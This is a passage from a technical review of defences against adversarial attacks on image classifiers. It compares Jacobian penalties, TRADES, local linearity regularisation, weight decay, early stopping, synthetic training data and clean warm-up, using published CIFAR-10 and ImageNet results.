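A larger comparison suggests why a smaller Jacobian need not mean more robustness. Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, started from the distances between images. The closest pair of CIFAR-10 training images with different labels is 0.212 apart in ℓ∞, almost seven times the usual budget of 0.031. Such a separation makes a perfectly robust classifier possible, as noted earlier. For classes at least $2r$ apart, their construction gives each class the score

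$$f_i(x)=\frac{1}{r}\,\text{dist}(x,\text{class } i)$$

and picks the class with the lowest score. For a real image the correct score is 0 and every other score is at least 2. Moving the image by $r$ changes each score by at most 1, so no rival can overtake. The argument needs both a limit on the slope and a clear margin.

Yang and colleagues then measured how steep trained networks are near test images. Their local Lipschitz constant is the average over images of

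$$\max_{\lVert x'-x\rVert_\infty\le\varepsilon}\frac{\lVert f(x)-f(x')\rVert_1}{\lVert x-x'\rVert_\infty}$$

which they estimated with ten PGD-like steps. Robust accuracy in the table is also under ten-step PGD, on CIFAR-10 at a budget of 0.031.

| Training | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Local Lipschitz constant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 93.8% | 0% | 426 |
| Gradient penalty | 80.7% | 21.3% | 28.5 |
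| Local linearity penalty | 91.4% | 22.1% | 94.7 |
| Adversarial | 83.5% | 43.5% | 26.2 |
| TRADES, weight 1 | 85.0% | 43.7% | 28.0 |
| TRADES, weight 6 | 84.5% | 48.6% | 13.1 |

The gradient penalty made the network about as smooth as adversarial training did, but gave half the robust accuracy. The penalised network classified only 25% of attacked training images correctly, against 93% for the adversarially trained one, so poor generalisation doesn't explain the gap. The likely explanation is that adversarial training has to keep the correct class ahead at the attacked image, while a gradient penalty can be reduced by shrinking all the differences between class scores, including the correct class's margin.

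Extra smoothness also improves robustness less and less. On a subset of ImageNet, a model trained with TRADES at weight 1 was seven times as steep as the adversarially trained one, but only 2.4 points less robust. On MNIST, a smaller network trained with TRADES at weight 6 was three times as smooth as the adversarially trained one, but 3.5 points less robust.

Smoothness is still a good indicator of robustness across models. *RobustBench* (2020), a public benchmark of robust models, found a clear relationship between the local Lipschitz constant and robust accuracy among models of different architectures. Its estimates of the constant come from a search, so they can miss the steepest point in the ball. *ECLipsE-Gen-Local* (2025) instead computes guaranteed upper bounds. These also agreed with the observed robustness of two MNIST networks, one trained for robustness and one not. But a correlation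 across finished models is weak evidence about the effect of adding a penalty to one of them.

### Directions the attack missed

Each PGD step follows one direction, so a Jacobian penalty might still reduce sensitivity in the others. In *Improving DNN Robustness to Adversarial Attacks using Jacobian Regularization*, adversarial training on MNIST left the average Jacobian norm at clean images unchanged, at 0.14. Adversarial training lowered the norm from 0.188 to 0.143 at images perturbed by DeepFool, an attack that searches for the nearest decision boundary, and adding the penalty lowered it to 0.055. Combining adversarial training with the penalty gave the most robustness, but the tests did not include PGD or AutoAttack.

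Newer results suggest the opposite. *Supervised Learning Has a Geometric Blind Spot* (Rajput, 2026) argues that adversarial training reduces sensitivity only in the attacked direction and may leave the model sensitive in others. To test this, Rajput trained small vision transformers on CIFAR-10 and estimated the Frobenius norm of the Jacobian of their internal representation. The norm was 34.6 with ordinary training, 8.1 with a random-noise penalty designed to reduce it, and 3.0 with PGD training at 4/255. Because the Frobenius norm covers all directions, the elevenfold drop under PGD training leaves much less for a further penalty to reduce.

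Rajput's evidence for the blind spot is the ratio of the average distance between images of the same class to the average distance between class centres. The ratio rose from 1.09 to 1.35 with adversarial training and fell to 0.90 with the noise penalty. This shows that adversarial training separated the classes less cleanly, but the ratio is computed on unperturbed images and does not measure sensitivity.

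The choice of norm also affects how well a penalty works. *Matrix-Free Two-to-Infinity and One-to-Two Norms Estimation* (2025) penalises the length of the Jacobian's longest row, the same quantity that Finlay and colleagues measured. On CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet, this gave better accuracy under single-step and PGD attacks than penalising the Frobenius, spectral or ℓ∞ norm. The result compares penalties only with each other, so it doesn't show how much the best one adds to adversarial training.

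*Adapting to Evolving Adversaries with Regularized Continual Robust Training* (2025) does measure an added gain. It adds a regulariser based on Gaussian noise to adversarial training with ℓ2 attacks on CIFAR-10. In the better of two settings, the results changed as follows:

| Test | Adversarial training | With noise regulariser |
|---|---|---|
| Clean images | 90.0% | 89.7% |
| ℓ2 attack, used in training | 84.0% | 84.4% |
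| ℓ∞ attack, not used in training | 7.6% | 16.9% |
| Average over 12 attacks | 46.0% | 49.5% |

The regulariser was close to redundant against the attack used in training, but it more than doubled accuracy against the ℓ∞ attack, to 17%. That is still poor, and training on ℓ∞ attacks directly would presumably do far better. Araujo and colleagues' layer-norm penalty showed a similar pattern.

### TRADES

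The most successful local penalty is a reworking of adversarial training itself. Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, split the error under attack into two parts: images that the network gets wrong anyway, and images that it gets right but that lie within $\varepsilon$ of a decision boundary. Their method, TRADES, has a term for each:

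$$\min_\theta\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\text{loss}\big(f(x),y\big)+\beta\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert\le\varepsilon}\text{loss}\big(f(x),f(x+\delta)\big)\Big]$$

The second term uses the network's output for the clean image in place of the label. It is a smoothness penalty over the whole ball, and the weight $\beta$ sets how much clean accuracy to trade for smoothness. The inner attack starts from a tiny random displacement because the gradient of this term is zero at the clean image. This objective is closer to the one in Roth and colleagues' theorem than the usual min-max problem is.

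With a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, increasing $\beta$ from 0.1 to 1 and then to 5 raised robust accuracy from 26.5% to 44.7% and 50.6%, while clean accuracy fell from 91.3% to 87.0% and 81.7%. In the main result, which used a larger Wide ResNet with $\beta=6$, TRADES had 56.6% accuracy under 20-step PGD, compared with 47.0% for the model of Mądry and colleagues. TRADES had fewer images near a boundary (28.3% of the test set, compared with 40.3%) but more outright errors (15.1%, compared with 12.7%).

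Most of this 9.6-point lead disappeared in a fairer comparison. Qin, Martens and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness through Local Linearization*, retrained both methods on the same networks and tested them with a stronger attack, which tries every wrong class separately and succeeds if any attempt works. The table gives accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. LLR is their own method, and softplus is a smooth version of ReLU.

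| Network | Activation | Adversarial | TRADES | LLR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wide ResNet, 40 layers | ReLU | 46.9% | 50.8% | not tested |
| Wide ResNet, 40 layers | softplus | 49.8% | 50.5% | 52.8% |
| Wide ResNet, 28 layers | softplus | 48.8% | 49.5% | 51.1% |

TRADES beat adversarial training by 4 points of robust accuracy with ReLU and by less than 1 with softplus. In the 40-layer softplus comparison, its clean accuracy was also nearly 3 points higher, so a larger $\beta$ might have made it more robust. The published TRADES model, a wider network, had 52.6% accuracy under the same attack. The built-in smoothness penalty therefore seems to help, but much less than the original figures suggest.

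### Deviation from the tangent plane

Local linearity regularisation (LLR) targets curvature. Qin and colleagues measured how far the loss departs from its tangent plane within the budget:

$$\gamma(\varepsilon,x)=\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert_\infty\le\varepsilon}\big|\text{loss}(x+\delta)-\text{loss}(x)-\delta^\top\nabla_x\text{loss}(x)\big|$$

Suppose the loss along some direction is $0.1+t+50t^2$. At $t=0.1$ the tangent predicts a loss of 0.2, but the true loss is 0.7, so the gap is 0.5. A gradient penalty at the clean image acts on the slope of 1 and misses the larger part of the damage. By the triangle inequality, no attack can raise the loss by more than $|\delta^\top\nabla_x\text{loss}(x)|+\gamma(\varepsilon,x)$, and LLR penalises both terms:

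$$\mathbb{E}\big[\text{loss}(x)+\lambda\,\gamma(\varepsilon,x)+\mu\,\big|\delta_*^\top\nabla_x\text{loss}(x)\big|\big]$$

where $\delta_*$ is the perturbation at which the gap is largest. LLR replaces the adversarial loss, so its results compare two methods and do not measure a penalty added to full adversarial training.

On the 40-layer network, LLR beat adversarial training by 3.0 points, but changing the activation from ReLU to softplus had already improved adversarial training by 2.9 points without any penalty. LLR was ahead only under the strongest attack. Under a somewhat weaker one, adversarial training was slightly ahead, 55.3% to 55.0%, so weaker tests had been overstating the robustness of adversarial training.

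On ImageNet at 4/255 the gain was larger. A 152-layer network trained with LLR had 47.0% robust and 72.7% clean accuracy, compared with 39.7% and 69.2% for adversarial training. These figures come from only 1,000 test images, but a gap of 7 points is well outside the sampling error. At 16/255 there was no gain. LLR had 6.1% robust accuracy, compared with 6.3% for adversarial training, and its clean accuracy was 13 points lower.

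LLR's results also seem to depend on the implementation. It reached only 22% on CIFAR-10 in a comparison by Yang and colleagues, who were not trying to get the best performance from each method.

### Fewer attack steps

Much of the practical benefit of these penalties is faster training. Qin and colleagues trained the ImageNet model at 4/255 with two attack steps instead of 30, which took 7 hours instead of 36 on the same hardware. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, ordinary adversarial training with one or two PGD steps produced networks with 0% accuracy under the strongest attack, because their loss had become so jagged that attacks with so few steps failed to find the adversarial examples. Penalising the tangent-plane gap alone, with two steps, gave 44.5%.

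Plain adversarial training reached 45.9% accuracy on CIFAR-10 with four attack steps and 46.1% with sixteen. The penalty therefore has about the same effect there as a couple of extra attack steps, and adds little or nothing to final accuracy. *Stable and Efficient Adversarial Training through Local Linearization* (2022) uses a similar penalty for the same purpose, to prevent *catastrophic overfitting*, the sudden collapse of robust accuracy when training uses attacks that take little compute.

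Changing the attack can prevent the collapse without any penalty on the network. The table shows AutoAttack accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 for a 28-layer Wide ResNet, averaged over three runs. The results come from *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025). All four methods train on adversarial examples made with a single gradient step.

| Training attack | Clean accuracy | AutoAttack accuracy |
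|---|---|---|
| Plain single step | 84.9% | 0% |
| Random starting point (RS-FGSM) | 80.1% | 35.8% |
| Added noise (N-FGSM) | 74.7% | 41.7% |
| Step measured in an adjusted ℓp norm | 79.8% | 42.4% |

A penalty should be credited with making single-step training possible only if it improves on the results in the last two rows. The network in the last row had 51.3% accuracy under 50-step PGD, 9 points more than under AutoAttack, which is another reason to discount the older PGD figures for TRADES.

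A penalty can also replace the inner attack entirely, as the gradient penalty of Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues did on ImageNet. Training with it still took about two and a half times as long per batch as ordinary training. Its accuracy under PGD stayed within 10 points of that of adversarial training at every budget up to 32/255.

*Adversarial Training Without Input Gradients via Low-Rank Householder Expansions* goes further and penalises the network's response along a few sensitive directions computed from the weights and the active units. Removing these directions from adversarial perturbations cut the attack's success rate from 28.0% to 9.2%, while removing the same number of random directions cut it only to 25.4%. Each epoch takes about as much computation as 2.8 PGD steps, 8.7 times less than 40-step training. The method saves computation but at best matches the accuracy of PGD training.

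## Whether the gain is only a cure for overfitting

Adversarially trained networks overfit badly, and a norm regulariser may help only because it reduces the overfitting. Farnia and colleagues' AlexNet was 49 percentage points more accurate on attacked training images than on attacked test images, and their margin bound relates this gap to the layer norms. If norm regularisers work only by reducing this gap, they should add little once early stopping, more data or a larger network has closed it.

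### Robust overfitting and early stopping

In ordinary deep learning, test accuracy usually keeps improving or levels off with longer training, even after the network fits every training image. Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, found that longer adversarial training can reduce robust test accuracy. They trained a 28-layer Wide ResNet on CIFAR-10 for 200 epochs with ten-step PGD at an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, and divided the learning rate by ten after 100 and 150 epochs. Robust test accuracy jumped to 56.8% shortly after the first learning-rate cut, then declined to 48.6% by the end, while the loss on attacked training images kept falling. Clean accuracy rose slightly over the same period, from 86.1% to 86.6%, so measuring it alone would not have revealed the overfitting.

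This decline is robust overfitting, and it also appeared on the other datasets tested. The table gives robust accuracy in percent under ℓ∞ attacks.

| Data | Budget | Best checkpoint | End of training | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 8/255 | 61.0 | 54.4 | 6.6 |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 56.8 | 48.6 | 8.2 |
| CIFAR-100 | 8/255 | 28.1 | 21.4 | 6.7 |
| ImageNet | 4/255 | 37.3 | 14.5 | 22.8 |

The ImageNet figure is imprecise because accuracy fluctuated widely between epochs. For ℓ2 attacks on CIFAR-10 with a budget of about 0.5, accuracy fell by only 2.7 points. Lowering the learning rate more smoothly made the decline more gradual but also reduced peak accuracy.

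In robust overfitting, the network resists attacks on the training images, but this resistance carries over less and less to new images. This differs from the catastrophic overfitting of single-step training, where stronger attacks succeed even on the training images.

The simplest remedy is *early stopping*, which keeps the checkpoint with the highest robust accuracy on held-out images. For a ResNet-18, 1,000 held-out images were enough to select a checkpoint with 53.1% robust test accuracy, compared with 53.3% for the best checkpoint of the run.

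Early stopping also removed the apparent lead of TRADES over PGD training. Under the attack from the TRADES paper, early-stopped PGD training reached 57.7% robust accuracy, against a published 56.6% for TRADES. The published TRADES model had itself been stopped soon after the first learning-rate cut. When Rice and colleagues trained TRADES to the end, its robust accuracy fell to 49.4%. A regulariser could therefore seem to add about eight points on CIFAR-10 just because its training stopped at a better time than the baseline's.

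### Weight penalties compared with early stopping

Rice and colleagues then tested whether other remedies could replace or improve on early stopping. They trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with an ℓ1 penalty, an ℓ2 penalty (weight decay) and several ways of varying or adding to the data, and tuned the strength of each. *Cutout* hides part of each image, and *mixup* trains on blends of two images and their labels. The last row is for training with 500,000 extra photographs that an ordinary classifier had labelled. The figures are robust accuracies in percent.

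| Method | Best checkpoint | End of training |
|---|---|---|
| Early stopping on held-out images | 53.3 | 53.1 (selected checkpoint) |
| ℓ1 penalty | 51.4 | 47.0 |
| ℓ2 penalty | 53.6 | 44.8 |
| Cutout | 53.3 | 51.2 |
| Mixup | 53.7 | 50.9 |
| Extra photographs | 59.8 | 52.9 |

Neither weight penalty could replace early stopping. The ℓ2 penalty ended 8 points behind it, or 4.5 points behind using the 48.6% given in an appendix for the same run. The penalties also added almost nothing to early stopping, and only the extra photographs clearly helped. At the best checkpoint, the ℓ2 penalty was 0.3 points ahead, within the sampling error, and the ℓ1 penalty was 1.9 points behind.

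With enough ℓ1 or ℓ2 regularisation, the training and test accuracy curves coincided and robust overfitting disappeared, but robust test accuracy was lower than with a weaker penalty. A penalty can close the gap between training and test accuracy just by making the network worse on the training images, so a smaller gap is not evidence that the penalty helped.

On this evidence, norm penalties look like a poor substitute for early stopping. But the baseline already had a weight decay of 0.0005, the smallest value in the ℓ2 search. The experiment therefore tested whether more weight decay than usual helps, but didn't measure how much the usual amount contributes.

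### The setting of weight decay

In 2018, Galloway and colleagues argued that weight decay was a better regulariser than adversarial training because it stayed stable in a wider range of settings, and that the two could work together. Most later work on adversarial training included weight decay, but researchers paid little attention to its strength. *Bag of Tricks for Adversarial Training* (Pang, Yang and colleagues, 2020) lists the settings of 21 earlier methods, of which four used a weight decay of 0.0001, nine used 0.0002 and eight used 0.0005.

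These differences mattered a great deal. Pang and colleagues trained 34-layer Wide ResNets of two widths on CIFAR-10 with PGD at 8/255, and kept the checkpoint with the best accuracy under ten-step PGD. The table gives accuracies in percent.

| Weight decay | Clean | PGD | AutoAttack | AutoAttack, double width |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 85.87 | 49.45 | 46.43 | 47.58 |
| 0.0002 | 86.14 | 52.08 | 48.72 | 49.03 |
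| 0.0005 | 86.07 | 56.60 | 52.19 | 53.26 |

Raising weight decay from 0.0001 to 0.0005 added 5.8 points to accuracy under AutoAttack and hardly changed clean accuracy. That is a larger gain than most of the regularisers discussed so far added to adversarial training. For TRADES, raising weight decay from 0.0002 to 0.0005 added 2.0 to 3.8 points, depending on the network and the other settings.

The two papers agree once we compare the weight decay values they tested. Rice and colleagues started at 0.0005 and increased it roughly tenfold at each step, while Pang and colleagues' main comparisons range from 0.0001 to 0.0005. Together, the results suggest that robust accuracy rises steeply up to about 0.0005 and then gains little or nothing. Weight decay is an important part of adversarial training, but a well-tuned baseline already includes most of its benefit. The best value also depends on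 the network. With activation functions such as ELU and tanh, Pang and colleagues had to use 0.00005 because 0.0005 made the results much worse.

The gain is more than protection against the late decline, since Pang and colleagues selected the best checkpoint of each run. Smaller weight decay made the networks learn faster at first and overfit sooner. But when Pang and colleagues lowered the learning rate early, before overfitting set in, a weight decay of 0.0005 still gave the most robust networks. Plots of the decision boundary also showed larger margins around the images at this setting.

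Weight decay helped less in shorter training runs, which gives some support to the overfitting explanation. Raising it from 0.0002 to 0.0005 added 3.5 points of AutoAttack accuracy when PGD training ran for 110 epochs, but only 1.1 and 1.4 points for two faster methods that ran for 15 and 24 epochs. Shorter training leaves less time to overfit, so reducing overfitting should help less. But the faster methods also used different attacks and learning-rate schedules, which could explain the difference equally well.

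Weight decay may help here by keeping the weights small enough for training to keep changing their direction, rather than by limiting amplification. A Wide ResNet has batch normalisation after most of its convolutions, so halving the weights of those convolutions barely changes the network's output but doubles the gradient with respect to those weights. The same learning rate then moves weights half the size twice as far, which changes their direction about four times as much. The accuracy figures don't distinguish this effect from a true limit on amplification, so they are weak evidence for spectral caps.

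### Larger networks

If norm limits only compensated for overfitting, and larger networks overfitted less, the gain from norm limits should shrink as networks grow. But doubling a network's width neither prevented overfitting nor much reduced the gain. When Rice and colleagues doubled the width of their Wide ResNet, robust accuracy rose from 56.8% to 58.2% at the best checkpoint and from 48.6% to 51.2% at the end of training, but the wider network still lost 7 points between the two. In Pang and colleagues' table, raising weight decay gained 5.8 points for the narrower network and 5.7 for the one twice as wide.

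So weight decay is still necessary in a larger network, at least up to this size. It also helps more here than extra width does. At a weight decay of 0.0001, doubling the width added only 1.2 points.

### Very small training sets

Overfitting should be worst with few training examples, so a spectral cap should help most there. Bietti and colleagues trained networks without batch normalisation on subsets of CIFAR-10. The table shows clean test accuracy in percent with data augmentation (random crops and mirror images).

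| Training images | Network | Weight decay | PGD | Spectral cap | PGD + cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | VGG-11 | 51.32 | 51.25 | 54.14 | 54.19 |
| 5,000 | VGG-11 | 72.80 | 73.18 | 75.14 | 74.61 |
| 1,000 | ResNet-18 | 44.85 | 45.80 | 47.12 | 47.47 |
| 5,000 | ResNet-18 | 73.06 | 72.53 | 76.23 | 77.19 |

For VGG-11 with 1,000 images, adversarial training did not improve clean accuracy, the cap added about 3 points, and using both was no better than the cap alone. With 5,000 images, the cap's gain over PGD alone fell from 2.9 to 1.4 points. We would expect this fall if the cap only cured overfitting, but for ResNet-18 the gain rose from 1.7 to 4.7 points. Without augmentation, the gain grew with the larger training set for both networks.

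These comparisons come from one subset of images at each size. Bietti and colleagues repeated several other comparisons on ten random subsets, but not the comparison of PGD with and without the cap. Even 5,000 images are only a tenth of the CIFAR-10 training set, so the results are weak evidence about what happens with abundant data.

The protein results fit the overfitting explanation better. Bietti and colleagues trained small convolutional networks to recognise whether a protein belongs to a given family, with 100 sequences for each of 102 tasks. They tuned the methods on half of the tasks and averaged the auROC50 scores on the other half. This score is higher when the network ranks true members of the family above other proteins. For the augmented version of the data, they replaced each amino acid at random with a probability of 10%.

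| Method | No augmentation | Augmentation |
|---|---|---|
| Weight decay | 0.432 | 0.544 |
| PGD | 0.488 | 0.554 |
| Spectral cap | 0.583 | 0.615 |
| PGD + cap | 0.615 | 0.622 |

Adding the cap to PGD raised the score by 0.127 without data augmentation and by 0.068 with it, so augmentation roughly halved the cap's benefit here.

Both experiments tested networks on unperturbed inputs, so none of these figures measures robustness. On CIFAR-10, Bietti and colleagues tried attack budgets as low as 0.003 and chose the one that gave the best clean accuracy. Adversarial training was serving as a mild regulariser for ordinary classification. The results show that a spectral cap can improve clean accuracy when labelled data are scarce, but the gain it adds in robust accuracy could be quite different.

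### Synthetic data and longer training

Since 2021, the largest improvements in robust accuracy have come from training on images made by generative models. The RobustBench leaderboard lists several versions of the same 70-layer Wide ResNet on CIFAR-10, all tested at 8/255:

| Year | Synthetic images | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | None | 85.29% | 57.14% |
| 2021 | 1 million | 88.54% | 64.20% |
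| 2021 | 100 million | 88.74% | 66.10% |
| 2023 | 50 million, from a better generator | 93.25% | 70.69% |

The training recipes differ in other ways too, but the total rise of 13.6 points is far larger than any gain from a norm regulariser on a strong baseline. A small ResNet-18 trained with 100 million synthetic images reached 58.50%, slightly more than the 70-layer network trained without them. Image quality also matters, since 50 million images from the newer generator did better than 100 million from an older one. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) reports that poor synthetic images limit the benefit of more data and computation. It attributes the expected plateau near 90% partly to attacks that change an image enough to fool people too.

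Wu, Song and colleagues (2025) ran a more controlled comparison in *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness*. They trained the same vision transformer for 1,000 epochs with different shares of generated images, using the same weight decay and other settings in every run. With only the original CIFAR-10 images, the network had 77.2% clean accuracy and 56.9% accuracy under 40-step PGD. With 90% generated images, it had 94.4% and 73.8%. Weight decay had therefore clearly not made up for the lack of data.

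Training on generated images also changes how long a network can train before it overfits. Suppose an epoch covers 50,000 images, of which 80% come from a pool of 50 million generated ones. Over 2,000 epochs, the network then sees each generated image less than twice on average, whereas the network of Rice and colleagues saw every training image 200 times. Wu and colleagues did not use early stopping. They tested the last checkpoint, and robust accuracy still improved with longer training. A smaller model went from 71.31% after 2,000 epochs to 72.52% after 6,000.

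If norm limits help mainly by reducing overfitting, their gain should be small when a model is trained on tens of millions of generated images. None of the published experiments discussed here tests this directly by adding a spectral cap to such a model.

### The best current results

One of the models with the highest robust accuracies on CIFAR-10 at an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 comes from *A combination of noise and bilateral filters* (2026). Stalder, Grewe and colleagues added random noise to each image and then smoothed it with an edge-preserving filter, in both training and testing.

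| Model | Training | Clean accuracy | AutoAttack accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large vision transformer (Wu and colleagues) | TRADES, generated images, 10,000 epochs | 95.76% | 74.97% |
| 82-layer Wide ResNet with noise and filter (Stalder and colleagues) | TRADES, 50 million generated images, 3,000 epochs | 90.12% | 74.32% |
| 94-layer Wide ResNet (RobustBench) | Adversarial training, 300 million generated images | 93.68% | 73.71% |

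The first two results are missing from the leaderboard, whose CIFAR-10 models for ℓ∞ attacks all date from 2018 to 2024, according to *VanillaBench* (2026). Stalder and colleagues' result falls to 73.00%, below that of the 94-layer network, under a version of AutoAttack that averages over the random noise. On CIFAR-100, Wu and colleagues' vision transformer reached 44.07%, compared with 42.67% for the best model on RobustBench.

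None of these recipes includes a spectral cap or a Jacobian penalty. Wu and colleagues kept weight decay at 0.5, which shrinks the weights about as much per step as Pang and colleagues' 0.0005 because Wu's optimiser multiplies it by a learning rate a thousand times smaller. Both TRADES models also keep that method's built-in smoothness penalty. The teams may never have tried other norm limits, so the absence of those limits doesn't prove that they are useless at this scale.

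Stalder and colleagues ran adversarial training at several scales, with and without an added defence that combines noise and a filter. The evidence is indirect because this defence is not a norm regulariser, but it shows how an added defence fares as training grows. The table gives robust accuracy in percent. For the models with the filter, the attack averages over the noise.

| Wide ResNet | Epochs | Without filter | With filter | Gain |
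|---|---|---|---|---|
| 28 layers, narrow | 400 | 58.28 | 62.36 | 4.1 |
| 28 layers, wide | 400 | 61.60 | 67.20 | 5.6 |
| 28 layers, wide | 2,400 | 64.40 | 70.90 | 6.5 |
| 82 layers | 3,000 | 71.41 | 73.00 | 1.6 |

Stalder and colleagues describe diminishing returns with scale, and suggest that large models either approach a ceiling or learn a similar transformation by themselves. The second explanation is another form of the redundancy argument. But the gain did not shrink between 400 and 2,400 epochs, although the longer run also used 20 times as many generated images. The sharp drop appears only in the last row, where the figure without the filter comes from another team that used three times as much generated data. Stalder and colleagues' other baselines may be too low. RobustBench lists 67.31% for the wide 28-layer network with 20 million generated images, and using that figure would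 reduce the gain from 6.5 points to 3.6.

### When overfitting does no harm

Overfitting does not always reduce robust accuracy, at least in theory. In *benign overfitting*, a model fits its training data almost perfectly, noise included, and still does well on new data. *Benign Overfitting in Adversarial Training for Vision Transformers* (Zhang, Ding and colleagues, 2026) proves that this can happen under adversarial training for a simplified transformer with one attention layer.

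In their model, each image consists of several patches. One contains a signal vector $\mu$ that determines the class, and the others contain random noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ in each direction. An attack may move every patch by up to $\varepsilon$. If there are enough training examples relative to the noise, and $\varepsilon$ is small enough compared with the length of $\mu$, gradient descent drives the loss on attacked training images close to zero. The error rate on attacked test images is then at most

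$$\exp\left(-C\,\frac{(\lVert\mu\rVert-\varepsilon)^2}{\sigma^2}\right)$$

for some constant $C$. This is their bound with the signal-to-noise ratio written out. The numerator is what remains of the signal after the attack. With $C=1$, $\sigma=1$ and a signal of length 3, the bound is 0.01% without an attack, 1.8% at $\varepsilon=1$ and 37% at $\varepsilon=2$.

Their training algorithm has no norm penalty. When the signal is strong, gradient descent learns it rather than the noise, so a norm limit has no harmful overfitting to prevent. The theorem does not guarantee this when the signal is weak or the budget is close to the signal's length. The images in this model are also all labelled correctly. Zhang, Ding and colleagues cite a contrasting result by Hao and Zhang (2024), who found that overfitting in linear regression with substantial noise increases both the Lipschitz constant and the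 error under attack, so a norm limit would have a clear purpose there. The late declines that Rice and colleagues measured show that overfitting is harmful for ordinary networks trained on the original CIFAR-10 images.

### Stability and the number of parameters

A different theory suggests why larger networks are more robust and why norm limits cannot replace size. von Berg, Fono and colleagues (2026), in *The Price of Robustness*, measure the stability $S$ of a classifier as the average distance from an input to the decision boundary. Unlike a Lipschitz constant, $S$ does not change when we rescale the scores. They consider a classifier that fits $n$ training examples of dimension $d$ better than the noise in the labels should allow, by a margin $\eta$ in the error rate. If it comes from a family with about $p\ge n$ parameters, then with high probability

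$$S\;\lesssim\;\frac{1}{\eta}\sqrt{\frac{c\,p}{n\,d}}$$

where $c$ depends on how the inputs are distributed. The symbol $\lesssim$ hides a constant and a second term that is small in high dimensions. Doubling the greatest possible stability takes four times as many parameters, and a network that both fits the data and stays stable needs on the order of $nd$ of them. For CIFAR-10, with 50,000 images of 3,072 values each, $nd$ is about 154 million. This is only a rough guide, because the constants are unknown and real images vary in far fewer than 3,072 independent ways.

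The bound contains no weight norms. Capping them may help training find a more stable classifier of a given size, but if the classifier fits noisy labels, its number of parameters still limits how stable it can be. In experiments on MNIST and CIFAR-10, von Berg and colleagues found that stability rose with network width and tracked test accuracy, whereas norm-based measures were largely uninformative. They also cite a comparison of more than forty complexity measures, in which many norm-based ones failed to predict how well networks generalise or even predicted the opposite of what was observed.

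A norm limit could still matter because the theorem applies only to classifiers that fit the noise. With 50 million generated images, $nd$ rises to about 150 billion, far more than the number of parameters in any of these networks. But a network trained on that many images doesn't have to fit every label, and if it doesn't, the theorem places no limit on its stability. On a small training set, a tight cap may also prevent the network from fitting every label by making the labels harder to memorise, as it did when Farnia and colleagues trained AlexNet on random labels.

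## What a pre-training phase changes

The main experiments on combining norm regularisers with adversarial training applied both at the same time. But many networks are pre-trained first, and a regulariser could act during that phase, the later one or both. The table lists four meanings of "pre-training". The *encoder* is every layer except the last and turns an image into a list of features. The *head* is the last linear layer and turns those features into class scores.

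| Pre-training | When a norm regulariser can act | What carries over |
|---|---|---|
| Clean warm-up before adversarial training | usually in both phases, as weight decay | only the starting weights |
| Norm-regularised training before adversarial training | only in the first phase | only the starting weights, which later training can change |
| Adversarial pre-training for a new task | on the new head or during fine-tuning | the encoder's low sensitivity, if later training preserves it |
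| Large pre-trained encoder | in pre-training or during fine-tuning | all of the encoder if frozen, part of it if fine-tuned |

Pre-training cannot have a lasting effect on a linear classifier. The adversarial loss is a convex function of the weights, and with weight decay it has a single minimum, which gradient descent approaches from any starting point. A deep network's loss has many minima, so the starting weights may affect where training ends. Whether they also affect robustness has to be tested experimentally.

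### Clean warm-up before adversarial training

*Ignition Phase* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) trained networks on clean images for 20 epochs and then on adversarial examples for 80. The comparison networks trained on adversarial examples for all 100 epochs. Both groups used 20-step PGD with an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255. The table gives accuracy in percent, first without the clean-image warm-up and then with it. MART and ADT are two other variants of adversarial training.

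| Data | Method | Clean | PGD, 20 steps | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Adversarial training | 70.16 → 72.97 | 40.88 → 41.46 | 36.23 → 36.21 |
| CIFAR-10 | TRADES | 72.07 → 77.85 | 23.65 → 28.45 | 19.61 → 21.91 |
| CIFAR-10 | MART | 68.92 → 69.22 | 39.64 → 40.22 | 32.27 → 33.74 |
| CIFAR-10 | ADT | 69.55 → 72.31 | 39.61 → 39.88 | 34.76 → 35.38 |
| CIFAR-100 | Adversarial training | 44.07 → 45.85 | 19.77 → 19.32 | 16.63 → 16.23 |
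| MNIST | Adversarial training | 99.47 → 99.49 | 96.85 → 96.94 | 48.74 → 46.49 |

The warm-up raised clean accuracy in every row, but its effect under AutoAttack was small and mixed. For plain adversarial training on CIFAR-10, two further comparisons gave gains of 0.45 and 0.87 points. The larger gain for TRADES probably reflects a poor baseline, since 19.61% is far below other teams' reported results for that method. Even the plain baseline was about 16 points below the Wide ResNets of Pang and colleagues. Wang and colleagues also tested the last checkpoint of each run, so part of any gain may come from fewer adversarial epochs leaving less time for robust overfitting.

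The warm-up's clearer benefit is that it saves time. For a ResNet-50, a clean epoch took 19 seconds and an adversarial one took 124, so replacing 10, 20 or 30 of the 100 adversarial epochs with clean ones cut training time by about 8%, 17% or 25%. Robust accuracy was 40.1% without a warm-up, 40.4% with a warm-up of 10% of the epochs and 40.1% with 30%, but it fell to 36.8% at 50% and 35.1% at 60%. The adversarial epochs replaced by a warm-up of up to about 30% therefore seem to have added almost nothing to the final robustness.

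After the switch to adversarial examples, the convolutional networks gained most of their robustness within about five epochs. Wang and colleagues attribute this to the features learned in the warm-up, which adversarial training only has to refine. They also suggest that the warm-up may lower the encoder's Lipschitz constant, but they did not measure it. Ordinary training usually raises that constant. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues' Swin transformer had steep loss gradients after ordinary training, which suggests the same.

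Their theoretical argument also has a gap. It bounds the final risk under attack by the average risk over all rounds of training, plus a term for how much the training images change between rounds. The bound requires the last round's risk to be no higher than the average. With a warm-up, the early rounds use clean images, which are easier to classify, so the average can easily be lower than the final risk under attack.

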